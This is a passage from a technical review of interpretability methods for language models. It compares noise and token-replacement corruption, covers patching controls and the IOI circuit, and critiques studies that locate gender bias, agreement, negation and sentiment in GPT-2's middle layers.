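Balancing the dataset cancels the influence of components that boost words for simple reasons, such as how common they are. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger. A component that boosts common words would affect the score without storing any facts about animals. If the dataset also asks which animal is smaller, the right answer switches, so this contribution cancels on average. Swapping the order of the animals does the same for a component that boosts recent words.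 This only works if the researcher averages signed effects, since averaging absolute sizes would still count the component.

Step 5 filters out pairs that would distort the recovery score, which divides by the gap in logit difference between the clean and corrupted runs. If the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, a patch that raises it by 0.25 scores 0.04. If the model gets the corrupted prompt wrong and still favours "Mary" by 3.0, the same patch scores 0.5. With this filter, the claim covers only prompts the model gets right. GPT-2 small fails so few IOI prompts that this hardly matters, but on a harder task the researcher should report how many pairs the filter removed.

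### Random noise compared with token replacement

Matched prompts take work to write, and some sentences have no natural counterpart. The main alternative keeps the prompt and adds random noise to the vectors that represent its key tokens. Meng and colleagues used this method in 2022 to study factual recall and called it causal tracing. Zhang and Nanda compared it with token replacement, scaling the noise to three times the standard deviation of the token vectors.

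One experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL restored five neighbouring MLPs at a time at the last token of the subject. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 when the prompt was corrupted with noise, but that peak was barely noticeable with token replacement. Across different window sizes, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as with token replacement.

Zhang and Nanda found that noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak. When they patched the MLPs of another model, GPT-J, on addition and subtraction, token replacement gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did. On multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed.

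For GPT-2 small, they compared the attention heads that each method detected as helpful on IOI and greater-than:

| Task | Corruption | Detected by logit difference | Detected by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Replacement | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 |
| IOI | Noise | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 |
| Greater-than | Replacement | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 |
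| Greater-than | Noise | 0.9, 7.10, 8.10, 9.1, 10.4 | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 7.11, 8.8, 9.1 |

On IOI, all of these heads belong to the published circuit, and noise also detected the duplicate-token head 3.0, which replacement missed. The greater-than results are less stable. With the logit difference as the metric, noise detected only two of the seven heads in Hanna and colleagues' circuit, along with three heads outside it, and it marked heads 6.1, 8.6 and 9.5 as harmful.

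Zhang and Nanda describe the greater-than results under noise as extremely noisy. This is fair for the logit difference, but with probability as the metric, noise detected five of the seven circuit heads and replacement detected only three. The stronger objection to noise is that its results are inconsistent across metrics. For example, head 6.1 appears harmful on one metric and helpful on another.

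The amount of noise matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right answer, so the prompt is hardly corrupted.

### Evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces inputs unlike the model's training data, so heads stop working as usual. They support this with three observations from IOI, which they call tentative evidence.

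The first concerns head 0.10, which on normal prompts attends from the second "John" to the first and helps to signal the repetition. Under noise, this attention largely disappeared, and the head appeared harmful on both probability and KL divergence. Head 0.10 is in the first layer, so it takes the noisy vectors directly as input.

The name movers' attention also differed between the two corruptions. On clean prompts, their average attention weight on the correct name was 0.58. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" kept this pattern but switched the names' roles. With noise, the weights on the two names were 0.26 and 0.21. This near-even split is weak evidence of disruption, because a model that only lacked information about which name repeats might also produce it.

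Restoring the S-inhibition heads gives more convincing evidence. In prompts with a replaced token, restoring all four heads gave the full recovery described earlier (1.04). In prompts with noise, the score was only 0.49, and the name movers' attention did not return to normal. If noise had removed only the signal these heads carry, restoring them should have given full recovery there too. Zhang and Nanda suggest that other corrupted information still reached the name movers.

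This difference is large for a claim about the middle layers, because the same four heads account for the whole effect with one corruption and half of it with the other. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement, with noise as a fallback for prompts whose tokens cannot be matched.

### Separating two signals from layers 7 and 8

Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the repeated name from "John" to "Mary" and the position of its first occurrence from first to second. The S-inhibition heads could reduce the name movers' attention to a particular name, a particular position, or both, and this edit cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

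Wang and colleagues separated them with six sets of source prompts. For each set, they ran the model on ordinary IOI prompts but replaced the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with those from a different version of the sentence. The table shows the versions for a prompt with the names "John, Mary … John".

| Names in the source prompt | Repeated name | Place of its first occurrence | Logit difference after patching |
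|---|---|---|---|
| John, Mary … John | Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Alice, Bob … Alice | Unrelated | Original | 2.45 |
| Mary, John … Mary | The other name | Original | 1.77 |
| Mary, John … John | Original | The other place | −0.99 |
| Alice, Bob … Bob | Unrelated | The other place | −1.96 |
| John, Mary … Mary | The other name | The other place | −3.16 |

Changing only the position lowers the logit difference by 4.54, enough to give the wrong name the higher logit. Changing only the name lowers the difference by 1.78, so the position signal is much stronger. Changing both lowers it by 6.71, so the two effects are nearly additive (their sum is 6.32).

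Wang and colleagues summarise the results as:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

In the formula, position is +1 for the original place and −1 for the other place. Name is +1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. The formula's average error is about 7% of the normal logit difference. All six measured values are above its predictions, by 0.28 on average, so the right name seems to keep a small advantage that neither signal explains.

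The same approach helped identify the source of the position signal. Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads from prompts with the repeated name in the other position. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching from prompts with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. These earlier heads therefore supply the position but hardly any information about the name. The S-inhibition heads attend directly to the second "John", so they may copy the name from there.

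Wang and colleagues also used source prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, which suggests that the position signal encodes the distance between the occurrences rather than an absolute position. They say they don't fully understand what either signal consists of.

These edits support the more specific claim that four heads in layers 7 and 8 carry mainly the repeated name's position and, to a lesser extent, its identity. Without them, the claim would be only that the heads carry information about the name. Because the experiment patched all four heads together, it doesn't show how much of each signal comes from any one head.

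### Changing a number without removing it

Replacing a token with another from the same category can rule out attention heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this on the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number from 0 to 100. GPT-2 tends to continue with a number somewhat larger than N, and also favours round numbers. They wanted to find which heads use N in this prediction.

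Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues intervened on each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads separately, giving it an input with either noise added to the number or a different number. They used KL divergence to measure the change in the model's prediction. More heads appeared to matter with noise than with a different number, including 5.6 and 6.1. The researchers suspected that these two heads only recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. If so, noise should lower the probability of a numerical continuation, while a different number should leave it unchanged. That probability was 88.1% in the intact model.

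| Heads given the altered input | KL divergence, noise | KL divergence, another number | Chance of a numerical continuation, noise | Chance of a numerical continuation, another number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 0.025 | 0.011 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 0.017 | 0.003 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 2.328 | 3.108 | 26.9% | 88.1% |

The results match the prediction. The last row also shows that a different number is not just a gentler disturbance than noise. It moved the model's prediction further than noise did when applied to all heads, yet the chance of a numerical continuation stayed the same.

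Head 5.6 may still carry a little information about which number came before, since its KL divergence was 0.011 rather than zero, but this is only 0.4% of the figure for all heads together. The result may also explain why noise flagged head 6.1 in Zhang and Nanda's greater-than test and token replacement did not. Their replacement prompts changed the start year to one ending in "01", which also kept a number in place.

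When the corruption replaced the numbers with different ones, a small set of heads explained most of the behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explained 72.8% of it with only heads 9.1 and 8.8, which also belong to the greater-than circuit, and 98.0% with eight heads. They caution that, without knowing the true mechanism, no one can be certain which corruption gives the more accurate picture. The heads identified using noise are valid detections if the question is how the model decides to write a number at all.

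### Controls for chance and for faulty code

Even with a good dataset, a researcher can choose the wrong heads by chance. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any real effect and the measurements contained only independent random error, the largest result would still be about 2.6 standard errors above zero on average. On new prompts, that head's expected measured effect would be zero. Researchers should therefore select heads on one set of prompts and test them on another. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026), for example, ranked heads on 938 pairs and tested the top ones on 402 others.

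A random split is not always enough, because a head that responds only to "Mary" can pass the test if "Mary" appears in both halves. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of errors in balancing parentheses, kept the numbers in its circuit-finding prompts out of its test prompts. For IOI, the equivalent would be to use different names in each half.

Ablating any four heads in layers 7 and 8 might do some damage, so to test whether the four S-inhibition heads are special, they should be compared with random sets that also have two heads from each layer. Excluding the S-inhibition heads leaves ten heads in each layer, which gives 45 × 45 = 2,025 possible sets. The number of sets tested limits how strong the evidence can be. If the S-inhibition heads were not special, ablating them would still do the most damage one time in six in a comparison with five random sets, and about one time in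 a thousand in a comparison with 1,000.

A null patch replaces an activation with its own value from the same run, which should change nothing. Any change points to a fault in the code, such as a rounding error or a vector saved at the wrong stage. But a null patch also passes if the code consistently alters the wrong head. Reading the activations back after a real patch can catch this error. If the patch targets head 7.9, that head should have its value from the source prompt, and the other eleven heads in layer 7 should have kept their own.

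*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, also recommends patching in unrelated states. If an activation from an irrelevant sentence raises the logit difference as much as the clean one does, the patch has not restored any specific information. This control detects interventions that only flatten the model's logits.

Confidence intervals show how much an average could vary with a different sample of prompts. If the effect of a patch has a standard deviation of 2.0 across 400 pairs, the standard error is 2.0 / √400 = 0.1, for a 95% interval of about ±0.2. This calculation treats the 400 pairs as independent, although they may come from only 15 templates. If the average effect also varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error for templates in general is at least 0.8 / √15 = 0.21, about twice as large. Adding more names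 to the same templates doesn't reduce this minimum. Researchers making claims about the task should therefore calculate the interval by resampling whole templates.

### Unseen templates

Testing on new templates checks whether the heads respond only to one sentence pattern. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares circuits from different templates in Pythia-160M and finds differences on IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement. It also reports a subject–verb agreement example in GPT-2, measuring each circuit's effect as a difference in probability. A circuit found on one prompt had an effect of 0.072 on that prompt, but a circuit found on a second prompt had an effect of −0.224 there, pushing the prediction the wrong way. The first prompt's circuit transferred fairly well to the second prompt, with an effect of 0.257 compared with 0.336 for the second prompt's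 own circuit. This is a single pair of prompts, so it shows that such reversals can happen but not how common they are.

A search may find different heads on a new template even if the model uses the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for the same copying task from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits differed even between repeated searches with words of the same frequency. But in every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most word-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The better test is therefore to take the heads found on one template and measure their effect on another, without selecting heads again.

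That study also included a positive control to check that its search could find separate mechanisms where they existed. It trained small transformers on a task with two rules, and ablations confirmed that six of them used different components for each rule. The search detected the difference in all six.

### What a narrow set of templates leaves open

The 15 IOI templates have much in common. Each introduces exactly two people and repeats one name once. In 13 of them, one person gives the other an object, and in the remaining two, one person says something to the other. None refers to a person by a pronoun. Patching between these prompts cannot show the effect of anything that is constant across them, and a head that matters only in other kinds of sentences will appear irrelevant.

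Natural text covers more of this variety, but it is harder to edit in a controlled way because real sentences rarely come in pairs that differ in one fact. Using it can also reverse an effect. When Al Mofael and colleagues moved from template sentences to natural ones, ablating the same heads shifted their score in the opposite direction.

An intermediate option is to change one feature of the templates. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the IOI circuit depends on detecting a repeated name, so repeating both names should confuse the model. They inserted a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the sentence that introduces John and Mary and the one in which John gives something away. To control for the extra length, they made another version in which the inserted sentence named John.

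| Prompts | Logit difference | Wrong name scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI prompts | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control shows that adding a sentence does not in itself hurt the model's performance. The second "Mary" causes the difficulty, as one would predict from the circuit. But the S-inhibition heads also attended to that second "Mary", which could not happen in the original prompts. Wang and colleagues say that their account of the circuit doesn't cover this case, so part of the heads' behaviour remained unexplained even though the prediction about new sentences was correct.

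## What studies of GPT-2's middle attention layers have found

Researchers using path patching have found middle-layer heads in both the IOI and the greater-than circuits of GPT-2 small. Researchers have used quite different experiments to make similar claims about gender bias, grammar and negation, but a study of sentiment points to later layers. Some of the disagreement may come from real differences between behaviours, but much of it comes from the choice of prompts, metrics and interventions.

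### Gender bias and where heads attend

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* provides some of the earliest causal evidence about middle-layer heads. Vig and colleagues used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where "was caring" makes sense if "she" is the nurse and "was screaming" fits better if "she" is the farmer. They measured bias as the probability of the continuation that goes against the stereotype, divided by the probability of the one that fits it. Changing "she" to "he" should raise this ratio, because the stereotype then links the pronoun to the farmer.

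For each head, one experiment kept "she" in the prompt but replaced the attention weights at the last word with those from the "he" prompt. This form of activation patching changes only where the head takes information from. Patching a head that attends to the same words in both runs but moves different information would have no effect.

In GPT-2 small, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger effects than the rest. Effects were also concentrated in the middle layers when all the heads of one layer were patched together, but not in a randomly initialised model. Of the three heads with the largest effects, 5.10 attended to the person who fits the stereotype, 5.8 to the words after that person, and 4.6 to the other person.

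Vig and colleagues ran the main analysis on 87 of 160 prompts. They removed the prompts on which the swap lowered the ratio, then the quarter of the remaining prompts with the smallest effects. The swap raised the ratio by an average of 24.9% on the 87 prompts but only 11.5% on all 160, so the main result describes prompts selected for showing the bias. However, the leading heads largely overlapped across other versions of the data.

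They also built a group of heads by repeatedly adding the one that most increased the joint effect. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of patching all 144, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. The other 134 heads may still matter, because many heads reduced the effect and so lowered the total that the ten had to match.

The sum of the single-head effects differed from the joint effect of all heads by only 0.7% to 11.3% across the GPT-2 models. Vig and colleagues conclude that the heads work mostly independently. This is plausible, though positive and negative interactions could also cancel out across so many heads.

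Patching neurons instead of attention weights gave a different result. The experiment replaced "nurse" with "man" in prompts such as "The nurse said that" and patched neurons at that word. The largest effects came from the word embeddings and the first layer, with only a small rise in the middle layers. This is unsurprising because the edit enters the model at that word and attention has not yet moved the information elsewhere.

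The single-neuron effects in GPT-2 small sum to 4.0, while patching all the neurons together has an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues call this synergy, but the metric exaggerates it. An effect of 1 means that the ratio doubled, so two independent neurons that each double the ratio have a joint effect of 3, although their separate effects sum to 2. On a single prompt, many tiny independent effects that sum to 4.0 would multiply the ratio by about e⁴, or 55. This distortion matters much less for the attention heads because their effects are small.

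### Two answers for subject–verb agreement

An English verb must match its subject in number, as in "the keys to the cabinet are on the table". One study of GPT-2 small points to attention layer 6 as the place where the model handles this agreement, while another points mainly to layer 11.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, started from the hypothesis that the model computes whether the subject is singular or plural. Their method, circuit probing, looks for this computation inside one attention layer or MLP at a time:

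1. Freeze the weights and add a mask that can switch off individual neurons, which here means columns of the weight matrices.
2. Train the mask until the remaining neurons write similar vectors for subjects of the same number and different vectors for subjects of different number. A penalty keeps the selection small.
3. Reverse the mask, so that only the selected neurons are off, and test whether the model still prefers "are" to "is" after a plural subject.
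4. Repeat the test with five random sets of the same number of neurons from outside the selection.

The mask's training does not reward damage to the model's grammar, so the ablation in step 3 separately tests whether the selected neurons matter. In GPT-2 small, ablating these neurons did the most damage in attention layer 6, while ablating the random sets did none. The result held for sentences with two distracting nouns, although the mask was trained only on sentences with one. Layer 6 also stood out for reflexive pronouns, where the model must choose between "themselves" and "himself" or "herself".

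The agreement and reflexive circuits in layer 6 share few neurons, so a claim about the whole layer would hide this difference. The model seems to compute the number of each noun before layer 6. Lepori and colleagues found neurons that do this in MLP 0, and ablating them reduced agreement accuracy nearly to chance. Layer 6 probably uses this earlier result to connect the subject with the verb or pronoun.

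A linear probe could recover grammatical number from early layers onwards, and most attention layers contained neurons that separated singular from plural. But ablation did substantial damage mainly at layer 6, so the probe would have been a poor guide to which attention layer the model relies on.

Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, used much shorter prompts. The basic prompt is a name, such as "Alice", and the correct continuation is "walks" rather than "walk". Africa replaced each head's output with its output on an altered prompt, for example one with a plural subject. Africa calls this path patching, but the procedure described is activation patching. Head 11.7 had the largest effect, and the heads with the second and fourth largest effects were also in layer 11.

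The different prompts may explain the different layers. In "the farmers that the taxi driver admires", the model has to move the grammatical number of "farmers" past another noun to the last position. In "Alice", the subject is already at the last position, so no head needs to move its number. Layer 6 could therefore still have a role in longer sentences, despite the late result for "Alice".

Africa then searched for a circuit by adding heads in order of their effect and keeping those that improved accuracy, with all other heads resample-ablated. Twelve heads in seven layers reached 65% accuracy on the basic prompts, compared with 70% for the full model and 50% for guessing. The basic prompts contain only singular subjects, so a circuit that always preferred "walks" would get every one right.

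| Prompts | Heads in the circuit | Circuit accuracy | Full model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 12 | 65% | 70% |
| Plural subject | 23 | 53% | 88% |
| Negated | 29 | 53% | 91% |
| Irregular verb | 97 | 82% | 93% |
| All variations together | 125 | 80% | 100% |

The expanded circuit performed close to chance on plural subjects, so there is little evidence that it tracks whether a subject is singular or plural. Africa is sceptical of conclusions based on the poor results, partly because the search adds heads one at a time and can miss heads that help only in combination. The larger circuits are more accurate, but a set of 125 out of 144 heads hardly localises the behaviour.

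### What the negation score measures

Al Mofael and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small handles negation through a small group of heads in layers 4 to 6. They built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates, but searched for the heads using only 1,340 pairs about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", split equally among five forms of negation. They ranked the heads on 938 of these pairs and tested the top ones on the other 402.

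Both parts use the same template and the same forms of negation, so success on the 402 pairs doesn't show that the heads matter in other kinds of sentence. The researchers reserved two more templates to test this but report no results for them.

Their measure, the Negation Effect Score (NES), compares the probability of the same target word t after the affirmative and the negated beginning of a sentence:

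NES = log P(t | affirmative) − log P(t | negated)

They treat a negative score as correct and a positive score as a failure, which is backwards for ordinary factual sentences. A model that handles negation correctly should give "France" a lower probability after "Paris is not the capital of" than after "Paris is the capital of", which makes the score positive. A negative score would be correct only if the target fit the negated sentence better.

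Reversing the sign changes which baseline results count as failures. Sentences about capitals had an average score of 2.04 and a reported failure rate of 100%, but the negation typically made the target about 7.7 times less likely, as it should. Sentences about driving vehicles had an average score of −2.26 and the lowest reported failure rate, 24.57%, but the negation typically made the target almost ten times more likely.

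The sign also affects the evidence for the heads. Al Mofael and colleagues ran the model on the negated sentence and inserted activations from the affirmative one, first for whole attention layers and then for single heads. The effects were strongest around layers 4 and 5, and heads 5.11 and 4.4 raised the score most. They interpret a rise in the score as a shift towards the affirmative meaning, but the invented probabilities below show why this can't be right.

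| State of the negated run | Probability of the target after the affirmative beginning | Probability of the target after the negated beginning | NES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 20% | 5% | 1.39 |
| Fully shifted to the affirmative prediction | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Target made less likely | 20% | 2% | 2.30 |

The patch affects only the negated run, so the score can rise only if the target becomes less likely there. A patch that transferred the affirmative prediction would move the score towards zero. Heads 5.11 and 4.4 therefore do the opposite of what the paper says. They may normally make the target less likely in affirmative sentences, or the mixture of affirmative and negated signals may make the target harder to predict. A score based on one word is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

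### Ablation, "rescue" and the reversal on outside data

Al Mofael and colleagues tested whether the top heads are necessary by setting the heads' outputs to zero at the last token of the negated beginning. The score on the 402 test pairs rose for all five forms of negation, though they plot the increases without stating their sizes. Ablating random heads had little effect, so the chosen heads seem to matter more than most.

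It is less clear what the heads matter for. The study ablated them only in the negated run, so anything that made the model worse at predicting the target would raise the score, even if the heads were unrelated to negation. Repeating the ablation in the affirmative run would address this, because a general loss would then lower both probabilities. Mean ablation over affirmative and negated sentences would also have tested more directly whether the heads carry information about the negation, because it keeps the constant part of their outputs.

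The researchers then inserted the heads' outputs from the affirmative sentence into the ablated run and called this a rescue. A rescue would restore the outputs that the ablation removed, which came from the negated sentence, and would by construction return the score exactly to its baseline. Inserting the affirmative outputs overwrites the zeros, so the result is the same as patching these heads without ablating them first. This repeats the original patching experiment with several heads at once and adds no separate evidence that the heads are sufficient for handling negation.

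The score rose further after this step. Al Mofael and colleagues accept that the step did not restore the baseline, but take the rise as evidence that the heads can bring back an affirmative bias. By their formula, however, the rise means that the target became even less likely.

They also tested eight of the heads on xNot360, an outside set of 360 sentence pairs:

| Run on xNot360 | Average NES | Change from the intact model |
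|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.762 | |
| Eight heads set to zero | 0.755 | −0.007 |
| Affirmative outputs inserted | 0.764 | +0.002 |

Ablation lowered the score here, whereas it raised the score on the template sentences. But a change of −0.007 means the target became only about 0.7% more likely, in relative terms, after the negated beginning. The paper describes the effect as small but consistent. With 360 pairs, a 95% confidence interval would exclude zero only if the standard deviation of the change between pairs were below about 0.07. Without an interval for the change itself, the simplest explanation of the reversal is that the heads have no reliable effect on this dataset.

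Al Mofael and colleagues suggest instead that the heads favour affirmative statements in the templates but respond to words such as "not" in natural text. If so, removing the heads from the template runs would help the model respect the negation. But the paper's main interpretation is that removing them weakens the model's response to negation. Their suggestion fits the results only if a higher score means a stronger response to negation, which contradicts the paper's definition of failure.

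The experiments support the narrower claim that, on one template, changing certain heads in layers 4 to 6 affects the probability of one word after a negated beginning more than changing random heads does. They don't establish that these heads reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### Sentiment and the pull of the last layer

A study of sentiment found evidence against a special role for the middle layers. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, expected early layers to detect positive and negative words and layers 4 to 8 to adjust their meaning to the context. The test used 8,000 sentence pairs with changes such as negation, sarcasm and stronger or weaker wording. Hatua patched each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers separately and measured the change in the output of a linear probe, which classified sentiment from the model's final layer with 95% accuracy.

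Layers 0 to 3 accounted for 15% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 8 to 11 for 46%. The effect was 6.7 times as large in layer 11 as in layer 0. The effect did not peak in layers 4 to 7 for any type of context. Hatua concluded that GPT-2 combines sentiment with context mainly in its late layers.

The grouping makes the result look more decisive than it is, because the original hypothesis covered layers 4 to 8 but the totals count layer 8 as late. Layer 8 ranked fourth, just above layer 7, so its share must be between 9.75% and 11.5%. Counting it as a middle layer gives layers 4 to 8 about half of the total effect and layers 9 to 11 about 35%. The average effect per layer is still higher in the last three layers, but the middle layers clearly contribute.

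A rise towards layer 11 could also come from the method, depending on which activations the patch replaced. The paper doesn't specify this, and the main possibilities have different implications:

- **The whole residual stream at every position.** This would turn the rest of the run into the source run, so the effect would be the same at every layer. The reported rise rules this out.
- **The residual stream at the last position.** If the probe classifies from this position, the effect would rise as information from earlier words arrives there. Patching after layer 11 would replace exactly what the probe takes as input, even if layer 5 had done all the work of combining the sentiment with its context.
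- **The output of one attention layer or MLP.** This would be more informative, but a late layer may only pass on what a middle layer has worked out.

Some sentence pairs also differ in length, for example when only one sentence contains "not", so patching activations by position number would misalign their tokens. The probe does not show whether GPT-2 uses the sentiment to choose the next word.

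The figures for types of context are also hard to reconcile. Hatua reports that seven of 15 types peak in layers 0 to 2, but also that 13 of the 15 have layers 9, 10 and 11 as their top three. If both counts use the same measure, they can't both be right, because a type's peak layer must be among its top three. Elsewhere the paper lists 14 types.

The results are evidence against a sharp peak in the middle layers, at least on this measure. They don't establish that the model integrates context in late layers, and they include no tests of individual heads to compare with the heads proposed for negation.

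### Does "middle" carry over to larger models?

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a better-designed study of negation in two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers. A typical pair of prompts is "An animal that is not an amphibian is" and the same words with "indeed" in place of "not". The metric is the logit difference between two answers, such as "dog" and "frog", so a general loss of confidence is less likely to be mistaken for a change in how the model handles negation.

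Zhou and colleagues also used the metric to separate the model's response to negation from its final answer. In Llama, "not" shifted the preference towards the right answer in 97.4% of pairs, but the right answer had the higher logit on only 50.5% of the negated prompts.

They used two interventions on groups of neighbouring attention layers, always at the last token:

- A version of path patching replaced the attention outputs with those from the "indeed" prompt. It kept the attention patterns of all other layers fixed but let the MLPs recompute.
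- An ablation allowed the last token to attend only to itself and to the first token, so that these layers could not bring in information from the rest of the sentence. Heads already place most of their attention on these two tokens, an average of 79.5% in Llama, so this should disturb the model less than inserting zeros.

In both interventions, attention around layer 14 was important for negation. Ablating layers around 17 instead improved accuracy, because attention there favours answers associated with the negated word, such as "frog". Ablating every attention layer from a chosen point onwards raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%, although the researchers chose the starting point that worked best on those same prompts.

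Zhou and colleagues also found that, around layer 14, the attention outputs after a phrase such as "not gas" promoted words such as "solid". In ratings by another language model, words related to the negated phrase appeared in at least one layer in more than 80% of examples, and the original concept was suppressed in more than 30%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model they studied mostly builds a representation of "not gas" and, to a lesser extent, suppresses "gas".

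Layer 14 would be late in GPT-2 medium and doesn't exist in GPT-2 small, so "middle" can only apply across models as a proportion of depth. In the table below, depth is the layer number divided by the number of layers. For gender bias, the table covers the heads that Vig and colleagues show as examples in each model.

| Behaviour | Model | Layers in the model | Layers found | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
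| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 12 | 4–5 | 33–42% |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 medium | 24 | 6 and 10 | 25% and 42% |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 large | 36 | 15–16 | 42–44% |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 XL | 48 | 16–17 | 33–35% |
| Reflexive pronouns | GPT-2 small | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Reflexive pronouns | GPT-2 medium | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Negation | GPT-2 small | 12 | 4–6 | 33–50% |
| Negation | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | around 14 | about 44% |

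Most of these layers lie between a quarter and a half of the way through the model. For gender bias, the pattern holds across four sizes of GPT-2. The results for reflexive pronouns don't support a more precise estimate, since doubling the number of layers moved the relevant attention layer by only one. For subject–verb agreement, Lepori and colleagues found no clear circuit in GPT-2 medium. They suggest that several layers may do the same work, in which case ablating one block at a time would not reveal any of them.

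The two negation results are at similar depths, but the GPT-2 experiments don't establish that its heads process negation. The study of the larger models is good evidence that middle-layer attention can process negation, but weak evidence that layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 small do so in the same way.

### Which claims go beyond single components

None of the five GPT-2 studies changed only one route between components, so they cannot show whether a middle-layer head affects the output directly or through later heads. Only Zhou and colleagues used a form of path patching, which tested how groups of attention layers affect the output but did not identify the later components involved.

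Joint interventions are more common, but they test different things. Vig and colleagues patched whole layers, selected groups of heads and all 144 heads, and compared the effect of patching all the heads together with the sum of their individual effects. Africa ablated everything outside a proposed circuit, which tests whether the circuit alone can produce the behaviour. Al Mofael and colleagues ablated their top heads together, but did not compare the result with the heads' separate effects. Lepori and colleagues ablated groups of neurons within one block, so backup components in other layers could have compensated. Hatua based all conclusions on patching one layer at a time.

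| Study | Behaviour | Main intervention | Where the largest effects were | Controls | Joint or path test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Gender bias | Patching of attention weights | Layers 4–5 of GPT-2 small | Randomly initialised model, other datasets | Joint, by layer and by groups of heads |
| Lepori and colleagues | Agreement and reflexive pronouns | Ablation of selected neurons | Attention layer 6 of GPT-2 small; layer 7 of GPT-2 medium for reflexives only | Five random sets of neurons, sentences with an extra noun | Joint, within one block |
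| Africa | Verb conjugation | Patching of single heads | Mainly layer 11 | Comparison with the full model, no random circuits | Joint ablation of all heads outside the circuit |
| Al Mofael and colleagues | Negation | Patching and zero ablation of heads | Layers 4–6 | Separate test pairs, random heads, null patch | Joint ablation of the top heads |
| Hatua | Sentiment in context | Patching of single layers | Layers 8–11 as grouped in the paper | None reported for the layer patches | Neither |
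| Zhou and colleagues | Negation in Llama and Mistral | Patching and ablation of attention | Around layer 14 of 32 | Two interventions, two models, several right answers per prompt | Joint, over neighbouring layers; path patching to the output |
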